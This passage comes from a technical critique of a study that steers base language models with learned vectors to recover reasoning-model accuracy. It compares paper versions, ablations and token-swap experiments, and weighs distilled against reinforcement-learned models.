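The loss is weaker support than it seems, because it measures how well the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's text. If reinforcement learning leaves a model writing much like its base model, the base model can predict that text well even without a vector. For example, if the base model gives each token of one reasoning model's text a probability of 60% and each token of another's 30%, the losses start at about 0.5 and 1.2. It would be fairer to compare how much each vector reduces the loss.

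### What changed from the October version

The October 2025 version had five pairs, four of them with distilled models, and a different conclusion. These were its results on MATH-500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
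| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The two larger distilled pairs did well here, so Venhoff and colleagues attributed the weak results to model size and suggested that small models have less clean steering directions. They also suggested that distillation may mainly teach a model when to use strategies it already has. In the 2026 version, they say the opposite about distillation.

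The abstract's headline figure of 91% came from QwQ-32B, which the October version described as trained by reinforcement learning. An earlier ICML abstract counts five reinforcement-learned models and four distilled ones, while the final abstract includes the mixed category. If the final percentages (8.5% for the distilled pairs and 11% with QwQ included) are simple averages, QwQ's own figure would be about 20%. A drop from 91% to about 20% for the same model would mean the result depends heavily on how the hybrid works.

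The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, also has two different scores on the same benchmark in the table, 59.4% and 63.4%. The four-point difference barely affects the 91% recovery, but using the higher score for the distilled Qwen-32B pair would lower its recovery from 57% to 50%. Recovery is even less stable when the gap between the base and reasoning models is small. On GSM8K, the October version's best recovery was 82%, or 1.8 of a possible 2.2 points.

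### What the ablations retain

The October version includes a comparison that is useful for the token-level question. Besides the category vectors, the method used one general vector trained on randomly chosen pieces of the reasoning model's traces. Venhoff and colleagues ran the QwQ hybrid with this vector alone, then replaced other parts of the method with random choices.

| Steering on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
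|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and the classifier's categories | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector alone supplied 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain, almost two thirds. Adding random vectors or randomly chosen categories contributed almost nothing more. The right categories added another 7.6 points, or 38 problems out of 500, more than chance would easily explain.

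o4-mini compared 500 answers written with the general vector alone to the base model's answers. The base model wrote terse numbered steps. With the vector it restated the problem, explained its reasons, recalled theorems and checked intermediate results. Both conditions used the same prompt, so the vector caused the difference, but a prompt that asked for this style might have had much the same effect. That would have been an easy control to run.

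The random vectors in this test had length 1, regardless of the length of the trained vectors. They may have been too short to have any effect, which would explain why the result is so close to that of the general vector alone.

In the 2026 version, the corresponding changes did far more harm. Randomly chosen categories recovered between 20% and 28% of the gap. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in one test and −8% in another, and random vectors recovered −28% and −13%. A negative figure means the hybrid scored below the unsteered base model. Because random vectors lowered the score, a general disturbance doesn't explain the gains. Both the choice of vector and its timing matter.

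We would expect the same pattern if the vectors only promoted words. A vector for presenting conclusions might favour "Therefore", which wouldn't help where the reasoning model would have written a number. Promoting the right kind of word at the wrong moment wouldn't help either.

The 2026 version doesn't test a single trained vector in place of all the category vectors. This is a serious omission, given how much the general vector achieved in October. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 76% depends on using separate vectors for separate behaviours.

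### Could the vectors just be supplying words?

The October version argues that just 15 vectors don't contain enough information to produce suitable output on hundreds of different problems by manipulating tokens.

This argument would work only if the vectors were used alone, because the reasoning model supplies new information at every steered token. In the QwQ hybrid, the program steered an average of 98 tokens per problem on MATH-500, and the autoencoder listed for QwQ has ten categories. A choice among ten options carries up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the choices could carry about 325 bits per problem, while a three-digit answer takes about 10. The limit on information is therefore far too loose to rule out that the choices encode answers, though this doesn't show that they do.

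The obvious control would omit the vectors and insert the reasoning model's own next token wherever the hybrid would have steered. Neither version reports this. Two papers by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team report similar experiments with other models and benchmarks.

The token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* used two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. The table shows the runs in which the base model wrote everything except the swapped tokens.

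| Trained model | Benchmark | Tokens swapped | Base accuracy | With swaps | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% | 12.7% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% | 32.0% |

Swapping about the same fraction of tokens as Venhoff and colleagues steer thus recovered essentially the whole gap without any vector. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same with several model pairs, including one from Open-Reasoner-Zero, the family of models trained by reinforcement learning that Venhoff and colleagues use. Its best rule replaced a token when the trained model gave it much less probability than the base model did. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy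 on AIME 2024, while replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly.

These results support the claim that the base model already has most of the abilities, since it wrote over 90% of the text in every row of the table. But they weaken the case that the vectors activate internal reasoning mechanisms. If a few well-chosen words can recover much of the gap, vectors that make such words more likely should too.

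Only a small change in the base model's scores would be needed to make these tokens more likely. Where the models clearly differed, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. If the base model gives "Therefore" a probability of 50% and "Let" 30%, their scores differ by log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.5. A vector that raises the score of "Let" by slightly more than that, relative to "Therefore", makes "Let" the most probable token.

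Many of the swapped tokens in *Sparse but Critical* would look interchangeable to a reader, yet they led to different solutions. Searching for extra uses of "Wait" would miss this kind of effect.

Still, token swaps give the base model more help than steering does, because the trained model can pick any token in its vocabulary, while the hybrid has only a handful of vectors. A vector for numeric calculation can't contain the result of every calculation, so the base model must work out which digit comes next. Recovering 76% of the gap with so little help is impressive and suggests that a general push towards a kind of reasoning step is often enough.

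But a vector could provide that push by favouring digits over words and leaving the base model to choose the digit. To test this, researchers could train one vector per category at the last layer, where it can only change next-token scores, using the same examples and timing. If these vectors recovered as much as those from lower layers, promoting particular tokens would be a sufficient explanation. If they recovered much less, later layers would have to be using the lower-layer vectors in a way that depends on context.

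The hybrids also provide little evidence about backtracking. In October's QwQ hybrid, four categories received 87% of the steering on MATH-500: stating known equations, presenting conclusions, numeric computations and planning next steps. Its responses averaged 920 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The hybrid seems to have gained most of its accuracy without much of the lengthy rechecking that steering studies usually target.

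### Why distilled models might be harder to rebuild

The large gap between 76% and 11% could come from new mechanisms, or from distillation changing many more of a model's word choices than reinforcement learning does.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) counted the tokens in models' answers whose rank had shifted relative to the base model. On one reasoning question, there were 15 in the answer from a model trained with reinforcement learning and 390 in the answer from a model trained by imitation. On a question that didn't require reasoning, there were 14 and 158. Longer answers have more places for a shift, which may exaggerate the difference, but *Sparse but Critical* also found a broader shift after imitation training than after reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-32B, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that 5.5% of the tokens after imitation training fell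 outside the base model's top three.

A few fixed vectors might not be enough to reproduce this many changes, even if the distilled model used no new mechanism. But some of the changes may only be stylistic, and failing to reproduce a change would lower the hybrid's accuracy only if later reasoning depended on it. The number of shifted tokens therefore can't explain the result by itself.

The pairs also start from different base models. In October, Llama-3.1-8B trailed its distilled version by 52 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-32B trailed QwQ by 23. A 15-point gain would count as 29% recovery for the Llama pair and 65% for the Qwen pair.

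A better-controlled experiment would train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning and a second copy to imitate the first one's traces. Because the two copies would write similar text, a hybrid that recovered the first copy's performance but not the second's would point to a difference in mechanism. If the hybrids did equally well, the weak result for DeepSeek's distilled models would probably be because they write so differently from their base models.

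### What this means for vectors found in distilled models

The contrast matters because many of the backtracking vectors described so far, including those in the earlier study by Venhoff and colleagues, come from distilled models. If distillation installs new mechanisms, a vector from one of these models may act on something that a model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have. If distillation mainly changes word choices, the vector may act on a learned habit of writing "Wait". In both cases, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in a model trained by reinforcement learning before applying the result to reasoning models in general.

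The weak result doesn't show that vectors in distilled models are token-level artefacts. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base models, where a vector can fail because the layers learned to respond to it only during distillation. Similarly, Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction that was present in the base model but increased backtracking only in the distilled one.

The confidence vectors that Cheng and colleagues tested give more direct reason for caution, because they tracked stopping in the two models trained with reinforcement learning but not in the distilled one.
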